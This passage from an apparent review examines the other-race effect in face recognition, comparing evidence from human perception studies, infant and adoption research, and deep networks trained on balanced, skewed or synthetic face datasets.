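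### Retraining a deep network

Deep networks learn all their features, so the account should apply fully to them. Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021) tested it on VGG-Face, an openly available network, in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network Reveals the Mechanism*. Of the people in the training set whose images they could still download, 1,984 were White, 211 were Black, 52 were Asian and 24 were from other groups.

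To test the network on new people, the researchers froze its features and replaced only the last layer, which assigns names. They trained the new layer on 100 images each of 300 people, 100 from each group, and tested it on 50 other images of each person. Because this training data was balanced across the groups, any gap in accuracy between them had to come from the frozen features or from the photographs. The network named the right person 77.6% of the time, compared with 0.33% for random guessing. It did better on White faces than on Asian faces, by 0.55 standard deviations. It also did better on White faces than on Black faces, by 0.35 standard deviations, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

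The researchers then retrained the same network design on three small datasets, one of 304 White people, one of 304 Asian people, and one of 152 people from each group. Each dataset had over 100,000 images. Only the training faces differed, unlike in the comparisons of Western and East Asian algorithms. The White-trained network did better on new White faces by 0.56 standard deviations, and the Asian-trained network did better on new Asian faces by 0.38. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other training objectives, one of them ArcFace, and both single-race networks again did better on faces from the group they were trained on.

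The arithmetic from the previous section splits these two gaps into 0.47 due to training and 0.09 due to the faces, in favour of White faces. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (2026), which compares networks with many amounts of training, also found that more own-group images help mostly with own-group faces.

The network trained on a mixture showed no significant gap, and Tian and colleagues concluded that balanced training had removed the bias, which goes a little too far. The measured gap was 0.16 standard deviations, and with 100 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.44. If the arithmetic is right, a network without a training advantage for either group would still have a gap of about 0.09, and a test of this size would detect a gap that small only about one time in ten. The mixed result fits the claim that uneven training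 caused most of the gap, but it doesn't establish that no gap remained.

### Whether crowding explains the errors

To test whether crowding caused the gap, Tian and colleagues calculated how strongly the original VGG-Face network's response to each face correlated with its responses to other faces of the same group. They also measured how far each face lay from the average of all the test faces. White faces were the least similar to one another and lay farthest from the average, as face space predicts for a network trained mainly on White faces.

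The farther a face lay from the average, the more often the network also named it correctly. The correlation was 0.58, so distance accounted for about a third of the variation in accuracy among the 300 people. Race accounted for less than 6%, so most of the link between distance and accuracy must hold among people of the same group. This is good evidence that networks, like people, recognise distinctive individuals more easily. The link is a weaker explanation of the gap between groups, because individuals can differ for reasons unrelated to how many faces of their group were in the training set.

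The researchers' own data allow a sharper test of whether lack of exposure causes crowding. If it does, Asian faces should have been the most crowded, because the training set had about four times as many Black people as Asian people. Instead, Black faces were more crowded than Asian faces on both measures, by 0.40 and 0.77 standard deviations. Yet the network identified Black faces slightly more accurately than Asian ones, though the difference was not significant.

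Wang, Sliwinska and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct patterns of neural response to faces from different races*, tested the same network on different photographs, using 90 pairs of faces from each group. The network was best at separating same-person pairs from different-person pairs for White faces, followed by Black faces and then Asian faces, the same order as the number of training identities in each group. So accuracy followed exposure in both studies, while crowding did not.

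The labels may be partly responsible. If "Asian" covered people from several regions, their faces might spread out more than those in a more uniform category. Lighting may also have made the photographs of one group more alike. Black faces could also lie close together without causing extra errors if the network placed each Black person's photographs closer together too. In the two-feature example, errors depend on the distance between people relative to the scatter among images of one person, so halving both, along with the threshold, leaves the error rates unchanged. Tian and colleagues measured only the distances between people.

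Bultygov, Seliutin and colleagues (2026) measured both in *DenseFace*. They found little difference between racial groups in how tightly networks bunch the images of a single person. To measure how crowded different people are, they found the 128 people nearest to each face in a reference set of 54,000, with equal numbers from four racial groups and both genders, and estimated how closely those 128 lay together. Faces of non-Caucasian people tended to lie in denser regions. This combination of roughly equal scatter and greater crowding meets the conditions of the two-feature example.

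The differences between groups became visible only after Bultygov and colleagues subtracted a fixed margin from the angles between people in the reference set. Before that, nearly all the angles were close to 90 degrees, as expected in a space of 512 dimensions, and the densities were almost the same for every face. Crowding did not consistently track accuracy here either. Of two networks they compared, the one with more even accuracy across groups had larger differences between groups in how similar it judged unrelated people to be. This is possible because accuracy also depends on how widely each person's images are scattered and on the threshold. Crowding is therefore a likely cause of false matches, but measuring it is a poor way to estimate how many occur.

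### Crowding in human brains and judgments

The human evidence divides in a similar way. Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 East Asian and 20 White adults in Toronto. The participants viewed photographs of 30 East Asian and 30 White men and pressed a key whenever an image repeated. For every pair of photographs, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from the recordings which one a participant was viewing. The more accurate the classifier was, the more the brain's responses to the two faces differed.

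The classifier did better with own-race faces in both groups of participants. The researchers used its results to build a 40-dimensional face space, in which own-race faces were 2.8% farther apart than other-race faces for East Asian participants and 1.4% farther apart for White participants. These differences are small but statistically reliable. Participants with a larger own-race advantage in the brain data also tended to have a larger one on a standard face memory test. The correlation was 0.68, or 0.41 after controlling for participants' race.

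These results fit face space well, but they give it less independent support than they seem to. The distances come from the classifier's accuracy, so lower accuracy and greater crowding are the same finding. Each man also appeared in only one photograph, so the classifier distinguished images and could not show whether the brain recognised a person across different photographs. The own-race advantage was significant in the first of the two recording sessions but not in the second, by which time participants had seen every face more than 60 times. Shoura and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned the faces. If so, this kind of crowding can ease within hours, at least for particular images, although a significant result followed by a non-significant one is weak evidence of change.

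The researchers also used the brain data to reconstruct each face as each group of participants appeared to represent it. For each dimension of the face space, they averaged the photographs according to their positions on it to produce an image of what varied along that dimension. They then combined these images to form the reconstructions. Another 46 people compared two reconstructions of the same man, one from East Asian participants and one from White participants. They tended to judge the version from participants of the other race as more typical of the man's race, younger and more expressive. Greater typicality would be expected if people represent other-race faces as closer to the average of their group. Face space does not predict the differences in apparent age and expression, so the distortion probably involves more than crowding.

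Shoura, Walther and Nestor (2025) reached a related result without brain recordings, using a method described in the Psychonomic Society's *The case of the missing information*. They asked people to compare real faces, then used StyleGAN2, a network that generates photographic images, to build faces containing only the information those people had used. The new faces looked real, but they had lost information that tells people apart, and they too looked younger than they should. This fits the idea that observers fail to use features that are present in the face.

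Direct judgments of similarity have produced the opposite result. In *Judging the perceptual similarity of own- and other-race faces*, Lall, Mah and colleagues (2024) collected similarity judgments online from 60 African, 60 Caucasian and 60 Chinese participants and used them to calculate a face space for each group. In these spaces, own-race faces were no farther apart than other-race faces. The judgments agreed moderately with those simulated from VGG-16, an image-recognition network.

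Töredi, Mah and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Differences between the perception and the recognition of cross-race faces*. They had 131 people from the same three groups repeatedly pick the faces most like a given one from a three-by-three grid. Contrary to the prediction, their choices placed other-race faces farther apart than own-race faces. The pattern depended on the combination of groups. African participants spread out Caucasian faces most, Caucasian participants spread out Chinese faces most, and Chinese participants spread out African faces most. Differences in contact with other groups did not explain this.

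The researchers replicated the result with new photographs, then used them in a memory test with 37 Caucasian participants. They recognised own-race faces better, even though those faces had not looked more different from one another. If this holds up, crowding cannot be the whole cause of the human effect.

Valentine's face space may still be compatible with the new results. Picking the most similar face from a grid shows how faces rank, but gives only indirect evidence of how far apart they are. People also made these choices with the faces in front of them, whereas in a memory test they have to retain a face. On Valentine's account, recognition depends on encoding error as well as distance. Larger errors in encoding or remembering other-race faces would therefore cause more confusion, even if those faces were no closer together in side-by-side comparisons. This explanation attributes the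 confusion to those errors rather than to smaller distances between faces.

Evidence from brain scans is inconclusive. Wang and colleagues scanned 28 East Asian and 29 White adults in York as they viewed either one face six times or six different faces. Face-selective regions usually respond less when the same face repeats. If those regions distinguish poorly between other-race faces, six different ones should reduce the response almost as much as one repeated face, and some earlier studies had found signs of this. Wang and colleagues found that the reduction did not depend on whether the faces were of the participant's own race. They did find a subtler difference in two of the four regions, where patterns of activity were more consistent across participants for own-race faces than for other-race faces.

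### Whether people and networks share the same crowding

The same study compared people with VGG-Face directly. In an earlier experiment, 70 Asian and 70 White participants had judged whether pairs of Asian, Black or White faces showed the same person. Wang and colleagues checked whether the network's similarity scores predicted how often people answered "same". Scores from the early layers, which respond to simple image properties, did not predict the answers. Scores from the last layers did for all three groups, most strongly for White faces.

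The network's scores tracked both Asian and White participants' judgments best when the faces were White. If the network shared a White observer's difficulty with Asian faces, it should have agreed more with White participants than with Asian participants about those faces. A simpler reading is that its features were better for White faces, so its scores on those faces were closer to the truth, and both groups of people were also often right. The comparison therefore gives no sign that people and the network represent the same faces as similar.

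Experiments with artificial faces address more directly why different groups might need different features. Soto and Martin (2026), in *Independent Control of Race and Identity Information Reveals the Hidden Structure*, used three-dimensional models of Caucasian, Asian and African facial structure, along with an invented "alien" race. They varied the structure typical of each race while keeping the information that distinguished individuals the same. Under these conditions, the other-race effect disappeared, and observers relied on the same features to identify a familiar face in each racial version.

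This disappearance is evidence against the idea that a face's race alone is enough to impair recognition, but it follows from the tuning account. In the two-feature example, the gap exists only because people in group B differ from one another on y. If they differed on x, as people in group A do, a learner that had kept x would recognise both groups equally well. It remains unknown how far real groups differ in the features that distinguish their members, and artificial faces built to be equal cannot be used to find out.

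A second experiment from the same laboratory is harder to reconcile with the tuning account. McCarthy, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning History Modulates Recognition but Produces Limited Changes in Feature Use*, also worked with alien races and found that what people had learned before affected how well they recognised the faces, but only slightly changed the features they used. Under the tuning account, recognition and feature use should change together. People may instead learn to measure the same features more precisely with practice, which would reduce encoding error.

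### Remedies that follow from face space

If the wrong features cause the errors, the direct remedy is to supply better ones. Valentine and colleagues describe an experiment by Hills and Lewis (2006), who trained White participants to use the features that Black participants typically mention when describing faces. The training reduced the participants' own-race advantage. The equivalent for a network is to retrain its features on more varied faces, as Tian and colleagues did. People can redirect their attention after a short instruction because the information is still in front of them, but a network that discarded a feature in training has to learn it again from images.

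Bultygov and colleagues tried an easier remedy, DenseFace, which has no obvious human equivalent. It changes how the system compares two face embeddings without retraining the network. When faces lie in a crowded region, a given angle between them counts as weaker evidence of a match than the same angle in a sparse region. The system needs no racial labels for the people it compares, although the researchers used a race classifier to assemble a balanced reference set. DenseFace consistently reduced racial differences in false matches across several strong networks and preserved their overall accuracy.

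Such a correction is limited by the information the embeddings still contain. In the two-feature example, the learner has lost y completely, so stricter matching for group B only exchanges false matches for missed ones. Real networks keep hundreds of dimensions and probably lose much less. Tian and colleagues go further and propose training methods that even out how distinct faces are across groups. But in their own results, Black faces were more crowded than Asian faces in VGG-Face and yet no harder for it to identify. Equalising the distances could therefore leave the error rates unequal, so developers would have to check false matches and missed matches for each group after using such a method.

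## How far more exposure and balanced data reduce the gap

If experience shapes the features that people and networks use, more experience with a group's faces should reduce errors on them. In networks, Tian and colleagues even reversed the gap by changing the training faces. In people, however, the amount of contact with another group barely predicts how well someone recognises its faces.

In 2001, Meissner and Brigham found a correlation of −0.13 between contact and the size of the other-race effect across 29 studies that had measured contact. Singh and colleagues later found a correlation of −0.15 across 207 statistical tests from 65 papers. As the contact hypothesis predicts, people with more contact tended to show a smaller effect. But squaring these correlations shows that contact and the effect share only about 2% of their variation.

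Even this estimate may overstate the link, because researchers are more likely to publish studies that find one. The correlation was −0.17 in published work and −0.06 in unpublished work. A standard correction for an estimated 26 missing results reduced the overall correlation to −0.05.

### Why contact barely predicts the human effect

Experience could matter a lot despite a weak correlation, because the correlation measures how closely differences in contact match differences in recognition among the people in a study. If they all had about the same amount of contact, the correlation would be close to zero even if experience caused the whole effect. Singh and colleagues point out that many of the papers report very little cross-race contact, so there was little variation in contact to detect.

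In nine of the tests, researchers had manipulated contact by training people on other-race faces. There the correlation was −0.38, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation. A simple model shows how much of the difference a narrow range of contact could explain. Suppose each unit of contact reduces the other-race effect by an amount b, contact has a standard deviation of c, and everything else that influences the effect has a standard deviation of s. Then:

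correlation = −bc / √(b²c² + s²)

If b and s stay the same, the correlation falls from −0.38 to −0.15 when c shrinks to about 36% of its original size. Contact could quite plausibly vary this much less in everyday life than between trained and untrained volunteers. But the link was weaker in more recent studies, which counts against this explanation, because many societies have become more diverse and that should have widened the range of contact and strengthened the correlation. Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers may now report null results more fully.

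Poor measurement is another likely cause. Most studies used questionnaires, which ranged from a single question to a 56-item scale. One of the most widely used, the Social Experience Questionnaire, had a correlation of only −0.08, which was not statistically significant. Other studies used facts about people's lives, such as years spent in a country where another group was the majority, but someone can live in a country for years without getting to know many people there.

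Random errors of measurement weaken a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of contact measure × reliability of recognition measure)

Reliability ranges from 0, when scores are entirely random error, to 1, when they contain none. If the true correlation were −0.38, random error alone would reduce it to −0.15 only if the two reliabilities multiplied to 0.15, for example if both were about 0.39. That would be very poor measurement, so a combination of random error and a narrow range of contact seems more likely. How long people had to remember a face does not appear to explain the weak correlation, which was almost the same for delays of a few seconds as for delays of minutes or hours.

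The −0.38 figure is based on only nine tests, and the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.17 and −0.56. The training also usually required people to tell individuals apart, so it tested more than exposure. The everyday studies measured different kinds of exposure, and contact before age 18 was more strongly linked to the gap than contact in adulthood.

Comparisons between groups avoid questionnaires, but their results conflict. Töredi, Mansour and colleagues emphasise in the review mentioned earlier that minority observers often don't show the effect, which supports the contact hypothesis. But Wong, Stephen and Keeble (2020), in *The Own-Race Bias for Face Recognition in a Multiracial Society*, found the effect among Malay, Chinese and Indian Malaysians when photographs showed only the inner part of the face, though not when the hairline and outline were visible. The amount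 of contact that participants reported did not significantly predict the size of their effect. Living in a mixed society is evidently not enough to remove the effect, although people there may still spend most of their time with their own group.

### Controlling everything a network has seen

Researchers can choose all the faces a network is trained on, so the share from one group can range from none to all. Comparing networks is therefore more like the nine training studies than the surveys, but with far larger differences in exposure. This explains much of the contrast between people and networks.

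Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel used this control in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*. They trained 1,224 VGG-16 networks entirely on images of White adults. The training sets had between 2 and 1,000 people, with between 1 and 300 images of each. For sets of up to 100 people, they trained 30 networks on each combination of number of people and number of images per person, because the results could depend on which images they picked. They then tested every network on new White and Asian faces.

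The table gives the own-race advantage, which is the AUC for White faces minus the AUC for Asian faces.

| Training images | Own-race advantage in AUC |
|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.016 |
| 10–99 | 0.073 |
| 100–999 | 0.088 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.164 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.175 |

The first difference was not statistically significant, but all the others were. The same networks also did better on adults than on babies aged four to six months, by 0.191 at the highest level of training. A network trained on one kind of face therefore does worse on other kinds, whether or not those faces differ in race.

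The networks learned something about Asian faces even though they had seen none in training. Between the last two rows of the table, their advantage on upright over upside-down Asian faces rose from 0.047 to 0.151, while their performance on upside-down faces stayed low, so they must have become considerably better at upright Asian faces. Because the own-race advantage grew by only 0.011 over the same step, they must by then have been improving on upright Asian faces almost as quickly as on White ones.

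The study has two limitations that testing more networks would not fix. Each network judged the same 40 same-person pairs and 40 different-person pairs from each group, so any peculiarity of those pairs affected all 1,224 results. Guy and colleagues also trained no network on Asian faces, which leaves open the possibility that the Asian pairs were simply harder. Because an untrained network performs at chance on every face, a difference in difficulty would be invisible at first and would produce a wider gap as the networks improved. The growth in the gap from 0.016 to 0.175 could therefore reflect both experience and the difficulty of the photographs. The reversal that Tian and colleagues found makes it likely that experience contributed a good part of the growth.

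Guy and colleagues conclude that experience is enough to produce a human-like other-race effect in an artificial system, but they do not claim that it is the only cause of the effect in people.

### Whether balanced training closes the gap

In a December 2025 preprint, *Diverse visual experience promotes integrated representations*, Akbari and Dobs trained networks on both Asian and White faces. According to Guy and colleagues, they found that this substantially reduced the other-race effect and that the networks came to represent both groups in one integrated space.

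However, balanced data can reduce the gap without closing it, and equal numbers are not always the best mixture. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) compared 89 mixtures of African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces. Each training set contained 5,000 people with 18 images apiece, all from BUPT-Balancedface, a collection with 7,000 people from each of the four groups. They tested on Racial Faces in the Wild, which has 6,000 pairs of photographs per group. They measured bias as the variance of the four groups' accuracies, so zero means equal accuracy. The table shows five of their mixtures for ArcFace, with accuracy in per cent.

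| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| All Caucasian | 66.5 | 73.1 | 84.2 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 40.9 |
| Half African, half Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

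The network trained only on African faces had a smaller variance and a slightly higher mean accuracy than the one trained on a balanced set. This would be surprising if unequal exposure were the only cause of the gap. The calculation used earlier for Western and East Asian algorithms explains it. The all-Caucasian network was 17.7 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on African faces, and the all-African network was 1.6 points less accurate on Caucasian faces. Half the difference between these gaps (17.7 and −1.6) is 9.7 points, which is due to training. Half their sum is 8.0 points in favour of Caucasian faces, which is due to the faces or photographs.

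Balanced training should remove the part of the gap that comes from the training data and leave the part that comes from the difficulty of the African test pairs. The balanced network's gap was 9.0 points, close to the predicted 8.0. Training only on African faces created an advantage for those faces that happened to offset the difficulty of the African test pairs without removing it.

Individual results from this study should be treated with caution. In one pair of neighbouring mixtures, replacing about 80 of 5,000 people, from Indian to African, lowered the variance from 12.2 to 8.2. Such a small change is unlikely to have such a large real effect, and the difference between all-African and balanced training is only slightly larger, so it needs the same caution. The general pattern is more convincing. The variance was 9.5 for training sets that were 60% African and 20.4 for those that were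 60% Caucasian, with the remaining people divided equally. A second type of network showed a similar trend.

Training on 25% African and 75% Asian faces gave the most even accuracy in the table, with almost no variance between groups. But accuracy was lower for all four groups than with balanced training, and Caucasian faces lost the most, at 8.6 points. Choosing a training set by variance alone would therefore have meant picking one of the least useful in the table.

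Another result from the same experiments is harder to explain by exposure alone. The network trained only on Asian faces scored 66.0% on Asian test faces, below the networks trained only on African faces (71.1%) and only on Caucasian faces (73.1%). The order was the same when Gwilliam and colleagues trained on all the available photographs of each group and averaged five runs. Indian faces showed a similar pattern. The researchers noticed that Asian and Indian faces filled more of the frame in the training photographs than in the test photographs, which may have made that training less useful. Whatever the reason, a dataset with equal numbers of people from each group does not necessarily train a network equally well for every group.

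### Which members of a group to include

Group labels can also hide imbalance. A person labeled Asian in a dataset may look much like people with another label, but a simple count treats everyone in the category as equally informative. Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025), in *Balacing Beyond Discrete Categories*, replaced the labels with continuous scores. They added a four-way classifier to an existing face recognition network and used its output to measure how strongly each image belonged to each group. They then averaged these scores across each person's images.

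They then reduced BUPT-Balancedface from 28,000 people to a smaller set. At each step, they removed the lowest-scoring person from the group with the lowest average score. For comparison, they removed people at random, which kept the numbers per group about equal.

With 14,000 people left, both methods gave a mean accuracy of 91.75%, but the standard deviation across the four groups was 0.55 percentage points with the scores and 1.62 with random removal. Using the scores gave accuracy about a point higher for African and Asian faces than random removal did, and 1.8 points lower for Caucasian faces.

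This comparison leaves out the accuracy lost by discarding half the data. Every group did better with the full set, which gave a mean accuracy of 94.79%, than with the 14,000 people selected by score. Accuracy for the African group, for example, was 93.4% with the full set and 91.0% with the selected half. Removing only 1,000 people by score did not reduce mean accuracy, but it lowered the standard deviation only from 1.39 to 1.17, and removing 1,000 at random lowered it to 1.27.

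It is also unclear whether the scores worked by finding more informative people, because the method took no one from the Asian group in its early rounds and so changed the size of each group as well as its members. A separate test by Neto and colleagues avoids this problem by keeping exactly half of one group and leaving the others unchanged. When they kept the 3,500 highest-scoring African people, accuracy on African faces was 92.8%, compared with 91.9% for a random half and 90.0% for the lowest-scoring half. The choice mattered less for Indian faces and made almost no difference for Asian and Caucasian faces. For some groups in this collection, then, which people are in the training set can matter as much as how many there are.

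### Synthetic faces

If real photographs of a group are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) built a generator that produces new face embeddings for a requested race, age and gender, and a second network that turns each embedding into images. To train a face recognition network, they made about 500,000 images of 10,000 invented people, spread evenly over these labels. They compared this network with others trained on two synthetic collections, Vec2Face and HyperFace.

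The fairness measure divides the highest false non-match rate of any racial group by the overall rate, at a threshold where 0.1% of different-person pairs are wrongly matched. A ratio of 1 means that no group has a rate above the overall one. Across five standard tests, the ratio averaged 1.531 for Vec2Face, 1.280 for HyperFace and 1.097 for SynthFaces.

The fall from 1.531 to 1.097 is a 28% reduction. The paper describes it as 40%, which is how much higher 1.531 is than 1.097.

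A more serious problem is that the fairer network was much less accurate. Its mean accuracy on the five tests was 76.4%, compared with 93.5% for Vec2Face and 88.4% for HyperFace. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute this partly to an earlier stage of training. Low accuracy can bring the ratio closer to 1 without reducing errors for any group. If a system misses 5% of true matches overall and about 7.7% for one group, that group's ratio is 1.53. If it misses 90% overall, no group's ratio can exceed 1.11, because the system can't miss more than 100% of a group's true matches. The SynthFaces network probably missed a large share of true matches at such a strict threshold, which would push its ratio towards 1.

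The networks also differed in design and in the amount of training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of balance. A fairer test would train the same network on two datasets from the same generator, one with balanced labels and one with skewed labels.

Balanced labels also cannot guarantee that the synthetic people differ enough from one another. The embedding generator was trained on about 50,000 real faces. Karpukhin and colleagues found that it produced unusually similar faces for combinations of labels that were rare in that training set, and they had to filter many of them out. The generator therefore produced the least variety for the groups that most needed additional faces, much as a person with little experience of a group sees its members as alike.

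### More people or more photographs of each

Someone with a fixed budget must choose between adding new people from a group and adding more photographs of people already in the dataset. New people show how faces differ from one another, while more photographs of the same person show how much one face can change with angle, lighting and expression.

Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people from each of four groups and 10 images per person. They added 12,500 images to one group, either as five more images of each existing person or as 1,250 new people with 10 images each. Adding images of existing people raised accuracy much more than adding new people in all but one combination of training and test group. The benefit also spread across groups, with additional Caucasian images improving accuracy on African faces almost as much as on Caucasian ones.

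Guy and colleagues compared networks each trained on 10,000 images, with splits ranging from 50 people with 200 images each to 1,000 people with 10 each. Neither more people nor more images per person gave consistently better results.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Gwilliam and colleagues tested what to add to a dataset that already had 10,000 people but few images of each, so it probably lacked variety within each person more than variety between people. Guy and colleagues held the total number of images constant, so adding people meant fewer images of each, and the two effects may have cancelled out. Their small test could also have missed a modest difference, and they trained only one network for each combination with 200 or more people.

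Neither experiment shows how far the gap would shrink for a badly underrepresented group, because neither started with very few people from one group and many from the others. Developers most need advice in this situation. If a training set contains only 50 people from a group, another thousand photographs of those 50 may teach a network little about how the group's members differ.

### When more data can close a gap

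Both the transfer between groups and the gaps that survive balancing fit a formula that Rolf and colleagues proposed in *Representation Matters* (2021). It estimates a model's error on group g from the number of training examples from that group, n_g, and the total number from all groups, n:

error on group g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^p + τ_g² / n^q + δ_g

The first term shrinks as the group's own sample grows, and the second shrinks as the whole training set grows. The third, δ_g, stays the same however much data a developer collects. The constants σ_g and τ_g scale the first two terms, and the exponents p and q determine how fast those terms shrink.

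Results from Neto and colleagues show why the formula needs both sample sizes. The table compares accuracy on a group after training on the full set, on the set with a random half of that group removed, and on the set with a random half of everyone removed.

| Faces tested | Full set | Half of own group removed | Half of everyone removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 93.4% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
| Asian | 94.2% | 93.0% | 91.1% |
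| Caucasian | 96.7% | 95.6% | 93.8% |
| Indian | 94.9% | 94.0% | 92.1% |

Removing half of a group's own people from the training set lowered the group's score by 0.9 to 1.5 points, while removing half of the people in every group lowered it by 2.8 to 3.4. More than half of the total loss therefore came from removing people in other groups. Much of what a network has to learn about faces is common to all groups, so a developer who balances a training set by discarding majority faces also removes data that helps the network recognize minority faces.

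An invented example with two groups shows what different remedies can achieve. In it, σ and τ are 1 for both groups and both exponents are ½, so each of the first two terms is one divided by the square root of a sample size. Group B is harder, with a δ of 3% compared with 2% for group A.

| Training set | People from A | People from B | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4.1% | 7.2% |
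| Balanced, same total | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| Mostly B, same total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Mostly A, plus 8,000 from B | 9,000 | 9,000 | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| Balanced, ten times the total | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |

Balancing the original set reduces the gap from 3.1 points to 1. The remaining point is the difference in δ, and ten times as much balanced data does not reduce it. Training on mostly B faces equalises the errors, as the African-heavy sets partly did for Gwilliam and colleagues. But compared with balanced training, it raises A's error by 0.7 points and lowers B's by only 0.3. Adding 8,000 new people from B leaves the same one-point gap as rebalancing, with lower errors for both groups.

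To know whether a gap will respond to data, a developer therefore needs to know where δ comes from. Chen and colleagues offer a way to analyse this in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018). They divide each group's error into noise, bias and variance, and the gap between two groups, 0 and 1, into the corresponding differences:

error on group g = noise_g + bias_g + variance_g

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

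"Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice. *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) defines bias, variance and noise for a single case, such as one pair of photographs. If the same kind of model is trained many times on different samples of data, bias is the loss between the models' most typical answer and the best possible one. Variance is how far the individual models stray from that typical answer. Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible method. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) describes it as error from disagreement between labels for the same input. In face recognition, a pair of blurred photographs might look exactly the same whether it shows one man or two brothers, and no amount of training could then settle which.

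More data most reliably reduces the part of the gap that comes from variance. Chen and colleagues note that a group can have higher variance because its sample is smaller or because its members differ more from one another, especially if the model is flexible enough to fit accidental details.

*Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (2023) works out all three parts for a simple linear model in which each group has its own weight, θ_g, and examples from one group teach the model nothing about another. A penalty, λ, pulls the weights towards zero to stop the model from fitting accidents in the data:

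noise = σ_g²

bias = (λθ_g)² / (n_g + λ)²

variance = σ²n_g / (n_g + λ)²

With λ at 10 and the other constants at 1, a group with 10 examples has a bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.025, for a total of 0.275. The total falls to 0.017 with 100 examples and 0.001 with 1,000. The noise is 1 throughout. If group A has 1,000 examples and group B has 10, raising B to 100 removes about 94% of the gap, although A still has ten times as many. A scarce group may therefore need far fewer examples than an equal share to close most of the gap.

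Bias shrinks in this model because it comes only from the penalty, whose influence fades as data accumulate. Bias can also arise because a model is too limited. The one-feature learner in the previous section had to fail on one of its two groups even with balanced training, and more faces would not have let it use a second feature. Closing that kind of gap requires a larger or differently designed model.

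Gaps caused by differences in noise are the hardest to reduce. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different amounts of noise, no model can have equal expected errors on both unless it gets additional information or adds bias or variance of its own. The additional information could be sharper photographs, or several photographs of each person instead of one. Adding bias or variance means doing worse than necessary on at least one group, as with the mixture of African and Asian faces that made recognition almost equally inaccurate for all four groups.

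Developers can test whether more data would help a group by training on a quarter, a half and then all of the group's data. If the model's error on that group is still falling steeply when all the data is used, collecting more faces should help. If the error has levelled off above another group's, the money is better spent on improving the model or the photographs.

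## Whether the timing of exposure matters

In people, the timing of exposure to other-race faces may matter more than the number of faces seen. Consistent with this, Singh and colleagues found a stronger link between contact and the other-race effect when the contact came before age 18. The importance of early contact could also help explain why contact predicts the effect so weakly, since a survey of adults' present lives would miss it. Developers often train networks in stages, and a group whose faces appear only in the last stage is in much the same position as people whom an observer first meets as an adult.

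### Infants and adopted children

*The Other-Race Effect Develops During Infancy* (Kelly, Quinn and colleagues, 2007) tested 192 Caucasian infants in Sheffield, aged three, six or nine months. Each infant looked at one face until its looking time had halved. The same face then reappeared from a new angle beside an unfamiliar one. Infants tend to look longer at new things, so an infant who spends clearly more than half the time on the unfamiliar face has probably recognised the familiar one. The table gives the share of time spent on the unfamiliar face for groups of 16 infants. An asterisk marks results significantly above 50%.

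| Faces | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 63.7%* | 58.3%* | 59.7%* |
| African | 60.9%* | 55.4% | 51.3% |
| Middle Eastern | 57.3%* | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| Chinese | 58.7%* | 56.4%* | 48.2% |

The three-month-olds recognised faces from every group, and the nine-month-olds recognised only Caucasian faces. Psychologists call this loss perceptual narrowing. The significance tests make the six-month results look clearer than they are. Infants looked at the new face slightly more when the faces were Middle Eastern than when they were Chinese, but only the Chinese result was significant, because the infants shown Chinese faces varied less. Between three and nine months, the average share of looking time spent on the new face fell from 59% to 51% for the three other-race groups, but by only four points for Caucasian faces. Kelly and colleagues do not report the interaction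 between age and face group, which would directly test whether these declines differed.

Every infant in the experiment was Caucasian, so it could show only half of a crossover. *Developing the Own-Race Advantage in 4-, 6-, and 9-Month-Old Taiwanese Infants* (Chien, Wang and Huang, 2016) provides some of the other half. Four-month-olds who saw only an oval containing the inner face could tell Taiwanese people apart but not Caucasian or Filipino people. Chien and colleagues suggest that infants gain skill with familiar faces rather than losing it with unfamiliar ones. Their account is closer to how a network learns, because a network starts with random weights and has no early ability to lose.

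Heron-Delaney, Anzures and colleagues (2011) found that training Caucasian infants on other-race faces prevented the other-race effect from emerging. Studies of children adopted into another country can test longer exposure, because the faces around these children change almost completely.

Sangrigoli and colleagues reported in 2005 that adults born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and nine recognised Caucasian faces better than Asian ones. The gap was as large as it was for French adults, so the adoptees' other-race effect had reversed. But the study had only 12 people per group, and everyone scored above 92%, which left little room for differences to show.

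De Heering, de Liedekerke and colleagues (2010), in *The role of experience during childhood in shaping the other-race effect*, used a harder test. They compared 23 children from China and Vietnam, whom Belgian families had adopted at between 2 and 26 months, with 84 Caucasian children. All the children were 6 to 14 years old when tested. They saw ten faces for three seconds each, then picked each one out from a pair, and repeated this with new faces. The Caucasian children scored 73% on Caucasian faces and 66% on Asian faces. The adopted children scored 70% and 67%, which was not a significant difference, so the researchers concluded that the usual effect had disappeared without reversing.

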